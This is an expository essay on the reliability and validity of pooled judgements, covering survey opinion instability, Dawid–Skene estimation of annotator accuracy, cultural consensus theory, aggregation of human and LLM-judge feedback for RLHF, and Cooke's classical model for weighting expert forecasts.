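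Averaging can also change what is being measured. A voter might consistently favour a larger role for government without having thought about who should own power stations. The 25-question average would measure that general leaning well, but a pollster reporting opinion about power stations would still have only one answer per person on that subject, as doubtful as before.

### Separating people by what they know

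Both accounts can produce the same overall correlation, so testing them requires comparing different kinds of people. If the questions are at fault, averaging should reveal stable opinions in every group, whereas if many people lack opinions, some groups' answers should remain unstable. Earlier researchers had compared people by general political knowledge and found mixed results. Following Converse, Freeder and colleagues used a narrower kind of knowledge, which was whether people knew which positions belong to which party. They counted a person as knowing this on an issue if that person placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

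The results depended heavily on how they measured knowledge. For the American interviews of 1972 and 1976, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. When they divided people into fifths by general knowledge, the correlation between the two interviews rose only from 0.57 in the lowest fifth to 0.67 in the highest. When they instead counted the issues on which each person placed the candidates correctly, it rose from 0.36 among people with none right to 0.88 among those with all four right. Across six such comparisons in the United States and Britain, the correlation averaged 0.34 in the lowest group and 0.82 in the highest.

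Adding questions barely helped the people with no correct placements. Freeder and colleagues could not test this on scales of 25 questions, because surveys seldom ask people to place the parties on so many issues. They grouped people by general knowledge instead, and found that averaging all 25 economic questions from 1992 and 1996 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth and from 0.49 to 0.86 in the most knowledgeable. By the formula above, the least knowledgeable fifth would have reached 0.88 if a single stable leaning had determined all their answers.

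Freeder and colleagues infer that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves. But averaging may have helped so little for a different reason. People who do not know which positions go together may combine liberal and conservative opinions in their own way, and even firmly held opinions would then largely cancel out in the average. Freeder and colleagues themselves mention that people with little of this knowledge often give strong answers on opposite sides, which makes them look moderate once averaged.

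Their results for single questions avoid this problem. Among people who could place the parties on some issues but not on others, they compared each person's answers on the two sets of issues. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the placements. Since the comparison is within each person, age, general attentiveness and other fixed traits cannot explain the result. It is also hard to reconcile with Achen's account, unless people happen to find the questions clearer on exactly the issues where they know the party positions. But on some issues, such as abortion, even people who could not place the parties had fairly stable opinions.

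Knowing their party's position made much more difference to people who also agreed with it. On most issues, people who knew the position but disagreed with it in the first interview changed their answers a great deal. Measurement error could explain part of this contrast, though. Suppose 80% of party supporters share the party's view and everyone answers accurately 82% of the time. Nearly half of those who seem to disagree in the first interview will then have answered by mistake, and they will appear to change their minds if they answer accurately in the second.

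Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a given policy. The estimate depends on what counts as stable. They first added up the groups whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.70, which gave 25% to 50% of the public. They then lowered the range because only 70% to 80% of people who knew their party's position agreed with it.

Even these stable answers may not be valid measures of opinion on policy. As Freeder and colleagues recognise, some people may adopt their party's position, or repeat it because it is the first thing that comes to mind. A loyal Democrat who gives the Democratic answer every time would pass any test of consistency, but that answer mainly measures loyalty to the party, even if the survey is meant to measure support for a policy among voters who have considered it.

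### Randomness in people

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) rejects both of the original explanations. It reports that across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when the same question was repeated. Chance alone would give 50%. The surveys mostly asked people to choose between two imaginary political candidates, each described by a list of characteristics, and repeated the choice a few questions later, when hardly anything relevant could have changed. In a related study of 9,472 people that used this method, nobody mentioned seeing a repeated question. The 23% average is also close to the midpoint of the range that Jenke and King estimate for a 1948 election survey, 11% to 33%.

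To test whether poor questions caused the instability, Jenke and King compared four older questions from the American National Election Studies with improved versions from 2008. The changes included labelling the answer options and splitting a question that asked two things at once. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also put the same preliminary question before both versions of a choice, so that people would have the same considerations in mind each time. This made no clear difference either, which is evidence against a simple version of Zaller and Feldman's account.

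Jenke and King offer a third explanation, "intrinsic human stochasticity", by which they mean that people's choices are partly random even when their beliefs stay the same. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote for four offices on that information alone. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people did something else. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did so. Psychologists call one version of this behaviour probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they think it is right.

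These experiments test for random changes in people's answers less directly than the repeated questions do. Someone who gives three votes to A and one to B may be hedging on purpose, or may think that B is probably better for one of the four offices.

The case against missing opinions also relies heavily on earlier work, including that of Achen and of Ansolabehere and colleagues, whose results Converse's model can partly reproduce. People could hardly have had an opinion about two imaginary candidates before seeing them, so they had to construct a preference from the list of characteristics. This makes the experiment more like an annotator's comparison of two new chatbot answers than a question about a long-running political issue.

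Question design may still matter. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their position on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Jenke and King therefore recommend simpler questions. Part of the difference between the two questions comes from counting any change as instability, so that moving from 4 to 5 counts the same as moving from 1 to 7. Random answers on a seven-point scale would change 86% of the time. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 attitude questions and found that those with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

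Attention also affected how stable people's answers were. When Jenke and King allowed only two seconds for each choice, answers were about as unstable as coin tosses. With six seconds, the rate of change dropped to 26%. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who said they had not been preoccupied at all. "Intrinsic" randomness therefore includes lapses that many survey researchers would call measurement error. Screening out hasty respondents would not remove the problem, because about 22% of people who took ten seconds or more still changed their answers.

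### What random answers do to a percentage

Random errors in yes-or-no answers pull a survey's result towards 50%, even if they are independent, because someone who holds one view can only err towards the other. A 23% rate of change would arise if everyone gave the opposite of their real view about 13% of the time. If 70% of people really favoured a policy, a survey would then find about 65% in favour (0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13). If only 2% favoured it, the survey would find about 15%, mostly opponents who said yes by mistake. A larger sample would not correct either figure. The error rate would probably be lower for an extreme proposal that almost everyone opposes, but estimates of rare opinions are clearly the most vulnerable to this distortion.

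Even with that limitation, averaging over people can preserve useful information. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined about fifty years of American opinion polls, including more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words. On over half of these questions, public opinion showed no significant change. Where it did change, they could usually connect the change to events or new information. They argued that individual answers fluctuate around people's underlying preferences, and that the fluctuations largely cancel out when the answers are averaged.

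Stable totals, however, do not show that most individuals have opinions. Suppose 40% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% of them favour a policy, while the other 60% of the public toss a coin. The total in favour is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%

Suppose 60% of the public has no view on a policy and answers at random, half in favour and half against, while 70% of the rest favour it. A survey of 1,500 people will usually find support within two or three points of 58%. If an event raises support among those with opinions to 80%, the total rises to 62%. Page and Shapiro could thus be right that the public responds sensibly to events even if Converse is right about most of its members. A pollster who reported that 58% of the public favours the policy would still be wrong, since only 28% favours it and 60% has no view.

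This example also assumes that people without opinions divide evenly. Scott Althaus challenged that assumption in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), using data from the American National Election Studies. He estimated how political knowledge was related to people's answers, allowing the relationship to vary with income, education, race and other characteristics. He then predicted how each person would have answered with the highest level of knowledge, and added up the predictions. If the errors of uninformed people had cancelled out, the new totals would have matched the original ones. They often differed, and on some questions the majority changed sides. Uninformed people also gave fewer opinions, so groups with less political knowledge had less influence on the totals.

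A small bias in the answers of people without opinions can reverse a survey's result. Suppose that 40% of respondents have a fixed opinion and 45% of them favour a policy, while 60% of the other respondents say yes because agreeing is easier. The total is then 54% in favour (0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 60%), although most people with an opinion are against. Asking more people would make this wrong majority more likely, as in the jury theorem when voters are right less than half of the time.

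Althaus assumes that people who learned more would answer like well-informed people with similar incomes, education and so on. But the two groups may differ in interests or values that the survey did not record, so the predictions do not show what people would really think if they learned more. Whether the gap is an error also depends on the survey's purpose. A government that wants to know how voters would react to a policy tomorrow needs their present answers, including uninformed ones. Althaus's totals are more useful for judging what would serve people's interests as they would see them if they were better informed.

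Zaller and Feldman point out that the order and wording of questions affect people of all kinds. Leaving out the uninformed would therefore not remove every shared error. A pollster can detect an order effect by giving two random halves of the sample the questions in opposite orders, as in the experiment on communist reporters. As with reworded items for annotators, the pollster can see the effect only after pooling the answers within each half.

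## Estimating annotators' accuracy from the pool itself

Statisticians can estimate each judge's accuracy from the pooled judgements without knowing any of the correct answers. If this works, developers may not have to validate judgements before pooling them, because they could do part of the validation using the pooled judgements. This is the most developed version of the objection that better statistical models can compensate for bad answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also find an assumption in RLHF that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. With this method, that assumption is provably true under certain conditions.

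### Unknown answers and unknown judges

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often doctors make mistakes when they record facts about patients. They could have counted each doctor's mistakes if they had known the true facts, or worked out the most probable facts if they had known each doctor's error rates. They knew neither, so they alternated between estimating the error rates from the facts and the facts from the error rates.

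Their model gives every judge an error table, with a row for each true category and a column for each category the judge might report. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a modern version of the model to the same data. They estimated that when a patient truly belonged in category 1, the first anaesthetist had an 86% chance of choosing category 1, a 10% chance of choosing category 2, and a 2% chance each of choosing categories 3 and 4. Because each true category has its own row, the model can represent a doctor who recognises healthy patients but underrates serious illness.

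The estimation has four steps:

1. Guess the true category of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in each judge's error table by counting.
3. Use the tables, and how common each category seems to be, to recalculate the probability of every category for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

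This is an example of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, the two answers are equally common, and the judges are really right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both kinds of question. With plenty of questions, the estimates develop like this:

| Estimated accuracy | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
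| Compared with the majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After recalculating once | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| At the end | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote flatters the two weaker judges because their own votes help to decide it. Recalculating gradually removes this advantage.

In this example, the final labels are no better than those from a simple vote. When Judge 1 disagrees with the other two, the other two are right 51% of the time, so the majority's answer is always the most probable one. It is right about 90% of the time. However, the analyst learns which labels to trust. A unanimous answer is right 99% of the time, while a label on which Judge 1 was outvoted is right barely more than half the time.

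Pullin and colleagues found almost no uncertainty about the true category for 40 of the 45 patients. That near-certainty depends on assuming that the anaesthetists' errors are independent once the true category is fixed. The first anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the model treats these ratings as independent. But a doctor who misjudges a patient once may well do so again for the same reason. All five anaesthetists also worked from the same completed form for each patient. If the form left out something important, it could have misled all of them, and their agreement would then have raised the model's probability for the wrong category.

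### Why agreement reveals accuracy

A little algebra shows how the method can work without known answers. Suppose two judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independently of each other. On a yes-or-no question they agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let q = 2p − 1 for each judge. This is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Replacing each p with (1 + q)/2 gives

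a = (1 + q₁q₂)/2, or 2a − 1 = q₁q₂

Two judges provide one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three judges provide three equations with three unknowns. Suppose that Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, Judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and Judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

q₁q₂ = 0.48, q₁q₃ = 0.32, q₂q₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only Judge 1:

q₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

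So q₁ is 0.8, which makes q₂ 0.6 and q₃ 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, calculated without knowing the correct answer to any question. The same form of calculation estimates the reliability of a survey answer from three interviews, with judges here in place of interviews.

### What agreement cannot reveal

The square root of 0.64 is also −0.8, so the same rates of agreement fit judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time as well as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The judgements alone cannot distinguish the two groups. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption that raters choose the correct category about 60% of the time. That is reasonable for anaesthetists, but less so for questions on which there is a popular misconception. A few questions with known answers would usually be enough to tell the groups apart, since a judge who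 is right 90% of the time will get at least three out of five right in 99% of cases.

Shared habits are harder to deal with. Suppose that Judges A and B always choose the longer of two chatbot answers, which is the better one 60% of the time. Judge C pays no attention to length and picks the better answer 80% of the time. A and B always agree with each other, and each agrees with C on 56% of pairs. The algebra then gives these results:

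| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 56% |

The best judge gets the lowest estimated accuracy, and the inferred label is always the longer answer. A majority vote would choose the same labels, but it would not estimate A and B to be perfectly accurate.

With only three judges, the data cannot reveal this, because three equations can fit three unknowns exactly. A fourth judge makes a check possible. If only a common answer connects the judges, q_A q_B × q_C q_D must equal q_A q_C × q_B q_D, since both are the product of all four values. If Judge D works like C, the left side is 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014. The analyst can then tell that some of the judges share something besides the right answer, but not which ones, because the same figures would arise if A and B judged quality flawlessly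 while C and D preferred, say, a formal tone.

If all the judges favour length, even this warning disappears. If ten judges try to pick the longer answer and each makes a few independent slips, their judgements fit the model perfectly. Their estimated accuracy is the rate at which they pick the longer answer.

Uneven difficulty also distorts the estimates. Suppose every judge is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The true average accuracy is 75%. But any two judges agree on 70.5% of questions overall, and the algebra gives an accuracy of 82% for that rate of agreement.

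Judges may also differ in what they are looking for. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to more than 3,600 teeth that five dentists had judged healthy or decayed from X-rays alone. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy. On another 789, only the fifth dentist saw decay. According to the fitted tables, the first four dentists recognised healthy teeth very well but were worse at spotting decay, while the fifth was much better with decayed teeth than with healthy ones. The model treats this difference as two patterns of error around one truth. It could also be a difference in construct, if the fifth dentist counted faint early signs that the others did not consider decay. Examining the teeth directly, which was thought to be less error-prone than using X-rays, would help to settle the question in a way that more X-ray ratings from dentists with the same habits would not.

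### Testing whether there is one answer to find

Anthropologists can't look up the right answers to their questions, because the answers are the beliefs they are trying to discover. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) developed cultural consensus theory for this situation. The method first tests whether the group shares a set of answers, then estimates what those answers are and how much each informant knows.

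In the model, an informant with competence D knows the answer to a share D of the questions and guesses the rest. With true-or-false questions, half of the guesses are right, so the informant's accuracy p is D + (1 − D)/2. Solving for D gives 2p − 1, which is q in the algebra above. The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard.

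Romney and colleagues put the agreement between every pair of informants, corrected for guessing, into a table. If there is one answer key, each entry should be the product of the two informants' competences, and a single factor should account for nearly the whole table. The table's eigenvalues measure how much each factor accounts for. Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be several times as large as the second, and every informant to have a positive score on the first factor. Later researchers often require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second.

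They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5. Competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers. The estimates were slightly too high on average, at 0.54 instead of 0.49, as one would expect if some questions were harder than others.

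The inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed, although the star was Kirk Douglas. The researchers found the calculated probabilities uninteresting because they were so close to 0 or 1, so nothing seems to have marked this answer as doubtful. A set of questions can therefore pass the test even when a shared error makes one of the inferred answers wrong.

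Small groups gave less precise results. Using only four of the students, two strong and two weak, Romney and colleagues still inferred 37 of the 40 answers correctly, but the agreement rates between pairs of students were noisy. One of the strong students answered 90% of the questions correctly. Applying the three-judge formula to this student and two of the others gives an estimate of this student's accuracy from 71% to 99%, depending on which two are used. Fitting all six agreement rates at once gave an estimate of 95%.

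The more interesting application used interviews that Susan Weller, one of the three researchers, had conducted in a Guatemalan town. She asked people to sort 27 diseases in two ways, by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines.

| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
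| Variation explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Informants with a negative score on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The answers about contagion passed easily, with an average competence of 0.82, but the answers about medicines failed. To check for two groups with different beliefs, the researchers separately analysed the 12 informants with positive scores, and their answers also failed. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold medicines.

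This is a check on validity, because it tests whether there is a common belief for the pooled answer to measure. It cannot be done on one informant at a time. Each of the 23 people might have had firm views about medicines and repeated them perfectly a month later. The researchers needed to compare everyone's answers to discover that a majority verdict on, say, tuberculosis would not represent a shared belief. They had to fit a model to the whole pool to learn whether to infer an answer key from it, so the check came before the final answers but still required pooling.

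A consensus may not reflect what the researcher intended to measure. Of the 24 informants, 17 classified polio as not contagious, so the inferred key presumably does too. This is good evidence of what people in the town believed, but polio does spread from person to person. The eigenvalues cannot show whether the researcher wanted to measure the belief or the disease.

There is also some reason to doubt the model's confidence in individual answers. Romney and colleagues report that it classified every disease with a probability above 0.9999, even though the informants split 14 to 10 on tonsillitis. If each informant had been right about 91% of the time, as a competence of 0.82 implies, a split this close would occur only about twice in 100,000 cases. Tonsillitis was evidently harder to classify than most of the other diseases, whereas the model assumes that all are equally hard. The researchers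 themselves advise against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any one question.

Nor does a good ratio prove that everybody used the same standard. Suppose three judges follow quality and three follow length, all with the same accuracy by their own standard. Let c be twice the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, minus 1. Ignoring sampling noise, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues is

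(1 + c) / (1 − c)

If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, c is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.5, so the test detects a problem. If it is better in 80% of pairs, c is 0.6 and the ratio is 4, so the panel passes even though half of its members are judging length. The two groups disagree mainly on pairs in which the longer answer is worse, which are the pairs a developer most needs annotators to get right.

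Romney and colleagues also cite some evidence that agreement correlates with knowledge. The anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna informants in Peru to name manioc plants in a garden, then asked them again later. Those who agreed most with other people also agreed most with their own earlier answers. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but people who shared a stable misconception would show the same pattern. Romney and colleagues say that preferences that differ from person to person require other kinds of model. Much of the data used in RLHF may record such preferences.

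### Recent models for human and machine feedback

Several recent methods apply the same idea to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying each difference in reward by the worker's competence, β:

P(worker chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

Each worker's competence works like the annotator coefficients in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, but runs only from −1 to 1, where 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Like Dawid and Skene, the researchers alternate between estimating the workers' competence and estimating the rewards. They use no questions with known answers, which an older method, Crowd-BT, needed to get started. In the researchers' experiments on real and synthetic data, the new method outperformed several others and still performed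 well when many workers answered at random.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the repeated estimates never make the observed choices less probable and eventually settle down. The proof does not show that the estimates identify the better answers. Multiplying every reward by a number and dividing every competence by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the researchers fix the overall size of the rewards, but this does not determine whether high or low rewards indicate better answers.

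A model can correct for a habit that annotators share if the analyst knows what to look for. Shejole and colleagues describe a 2019 method, FactorBT, that includes irrelevant features of the task, such as an answer's position on the screen, and estimates how strongly each worker responds to them. It could separate a preference for the left-hand side from a preference for an answer, provided that the answers' positions varied and somebody recorded them. Length would be harder to correct for, because a longer answer may also be more helpful, so somebody has to decide how much of its appeal is legitimate.

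In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to find judges' shared habits without naming them in advance. Their judges are language models, which tend to make similar mistakes because they are trained in similar ways. The method estimates several hidden factors behind the judges' scores, one of them quality and the others influences such as verbosity. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. The 26.8% figure is the best result, not the average, but it shows that modelling shared errors can help even when no labels are available to fit the model.

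The method must still identify which factor is quality. By default, one version assumes that quality is whatever produces the strongest shared variation among the judges. If the judges respond more strongly to verbosity than to quality, this default would select verbosity and treat quality as the distortion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the default can fail, and they suggest using a small set of human ratings as an anchor when it might. Those ratings would prevent the error only if they were valid, so the question of validity remains, although for a much smaller set of judgements. The mathematical guarantee for this version also assumes that the factors are independent, but longer answers are often better.

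Shared errors among language models are common enough for this to matter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes the consequence for panels of such judges. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine judges to two. An estimate based on the agreement algebra would count the same correlation as accuracy.

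The consensus test can also mislead here. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), researchers had a language model answer 310 moral dilemmas as four personas from the same country, for each of 20 countries. All 20 panels passed, with a median ratio of 23 for one model and 22 for another, compared with about 5 for the students and 9 for the Guatemalan answers on contagion. The researchers used the test only to check that the panels had not split into unrelated views, and they conclude that the personas share a coherent consensus. But all four personas ran on the same model and agreed about 95% of the time. A single model answering four times would produce a high ratio whether or not its answers resembled those of anyone in the country.

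*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses the theory to compare language models with people who answered surveys, which at least brings in answers from outside the model. But its measure of competence differs from the original. It divides each respondent's score on the first factor by a value near the top of the group's range, so the people who agree most with the consensus get a competence of about 1 even if the consensus is weak. A competence of 0.9 therefore means someone is close to the group's most typical members, not that they know 90% of the answers.

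Some researchers don't try to find a true answer. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. They used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the answers of the other 19 would be distributed. One method adjusted the distribution of the workers' answers towards a prior expectation. The other used a model that had learned from earlier questions how individual workers' answers related to those of the whole group. To predict as well as the first method, the learned model needed 54% fewer people on an 11-point scale and 44% fewer on a five-point scale. With yes-or-no answers, it had almost no advantage.

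Because the target is what other people will answer, the researchers can check every prediction against real data. Disagreement is something to predict rather than an error to remove, so the approach suits community views well. But the workers who supplied the test answers had read the same Thai translations as everyone else. If a translation turned "comfortable" into something closer to "willing", both groups would probably have misread the question in the same way, and the model would have scored well for predicting the misreading.

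## Expert forecasts weighted by test questions

An analyst who knows some of the correct answers can test people directly instead of inferring their accuracy from how well they agree. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, used this idea to develop a way of pooling expert forecasts. In his classical model, named after classical hypothesis testing, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions of interest. Their scores on the test questions determine how much weight their other answers get, and few practices come closer to meeting the priority claim. Analysts use the method where data are lacking, for example to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

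A test question needs an answer that the experts don't know but that the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. Experts give three numbers for each question, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 50, 150 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, an even chance that it is below 150, and a 95% chance that it is below 600.

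### From test scores to weights

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the ranges in about these proportions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

D = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p)

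Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a range, and p is the share that should have. A range with no answers adds nothing to D. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are ten test questions, and an overconfident expert's true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the ranges. Then

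D = 20 × (0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45)) ≈ 6.2

and the calibration score is about 0.10. For a more cautious expert with 0, 5, 5 and 0, D is about 2.1 and the score is about 0.55. Other results are possible too:

| True answers in each range | Likely fault | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | None | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Intervals slightly too wide, if anything | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Intervals too narrow | 0.10 |
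| 0, 0, 9, 1 | Estimates too low | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Intervals far too narrow | 0.002 |

The expert with counts of 0, 0, 9 and 1 gave 90% intervals that contained nine of the ten true answers, as they should, but all ten answers were above the expert's middle estimates. An analyst can detect this kind of constant bias by comparing the judgements with known answers, but not from the judgements alone.

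Someone could be well calibrated by giving very wide intervals, so there is also an information score for narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. The score compares the probability p that an expert gives to each part of this range with the share r of the range that the part takes up:

information = the sum over the four parts of p × ln(p/r)

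If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. In this example, halving the interval roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If only calibration counted, the cautious expert above would get over five times the weight of the overconfident one. If the cautious expert's information score is 0.55 and the overconfident expert's is 1.15, the products are about 0.30 and 0.12, so they get 72% and 28% of the weight. With a cutoff above 0.10, the cautious expert would get all the weight.

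According to Cooke, without a cutoff to exclude low scorers, experts could sometimes raise their long-run expected score by misreporting their beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one whose pooled forecast scores best on the test questions. The pool often depends on one or two experts. The method tests experts before using their forecasts, but the analyst has to pool their answers to the test questions to decide whom to leave out.

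A badly calibrated forecaster can also be more informative than a well-calibrated one. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of those given a 15% chance, and so on. The other uses the same percentages equally often, but it never rains when this forecaster says 45% or less and always rains when the forecaster says 55% or more. A common scoring rule that marks each forecast separately gives the calibrated forecaster 0.665 and the other a better score of 0.835. Cooke considers this a reason to reject such rules. But a farmer who noticed the pattern would learn far more from the badly calibrated forecaster. Which forecaster is the better expert depends on whether the construct being measured is calibration or the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

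### Good pools of poor forecasts

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate on the test questions. But when analysts pooled each panel's forecasts with equal weights, ignoring test performance, the pooled forecast's calibration score was below 0.05 in only one study.

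This is possible because the method averages whole probability distributions. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their distributions gives each interval about a 45% chance, which allows for either expert being wrong. Averaging the endpoints of their intervals would give 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Overconfident experts who disagree can therefore produce a combined forecast that is much less overconfident than their own.

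Judgements that fail a check individually can produce a combined result that passes it, which is a problem for a strict reading of the claim that validity must be established first. However, equal weighting achieves this accuracy through wide, often uninformative forecasts, and it fails when the experts all err in the same direction.

### Performance weights against equal weights

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published a database of 45 studies that used the classical model. Weights based on performance had usually beaten equal weights, but the researchers had scored the combined forecasts on the same questions that set the weights. To test the method on other questions, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in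 only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

Cooke objected that this test is biased against performance weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates the bias with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. They have done equally well, so the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads looks four times as good, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast against the tail just removed. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

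*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) set the experts' weights using half of the test questions and tested those weights on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons across 13 studies. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least 20 wins about once in 800 times, but each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts. Counted by study, performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and won one of the two in the other two. Excluding those two split studies, chance alone would produce nine or more wins in 11 studies about 3% of the time.

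Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights, scored those weights on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that performance weights scored twice as high as equal weights, where the score is calibration multiplied by information.

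| Questions used for scoring | Studies | Won by performance weights | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones that set the weights | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| The remaining 20% (2017) | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| The remaining 20% (2020) | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

Most, but not all, of the apparent advantage therefore disappears on new questions. In the 2017 analysis, the ratio also varied greatly between studies, from 0.44 for one of surgical procedures to 7.5 for one of errors by flight crews. The weights helped most when a panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert.

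The remaining gain comes from narrower forecasts. On new questions, performance-weighted pools had about twice the information of equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that evaluating the weights with the formula that produced them may favour the method. Cross-validation does not remove this possible bias, because it still uses the same formula to score the new questions.

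The formula can reward overconfidence when there are few questions to score. A study with ten test questions leaves only two after an 80% split. If a perfectly calibrated expert whose uncertainty follows a bell curve halved the width of every interval, the 90% intervals would contain only about 59% of true answers. But the average calibration score on two questions would drop only from about 0.56 to 0.32 while the information roughly doubled, so the combined score would rise by more than a tenth. With five questions, severe overconfidence of this kind would slightly lower the combined score, because the average calibration score falls from 0.50 to 0.23 in Cooke's simulations. The even splits in Colson and Cooke's data are therefore a fairer test, and in those, performance weights won in 22 of 33 studies, with an average ratio of 1.28.

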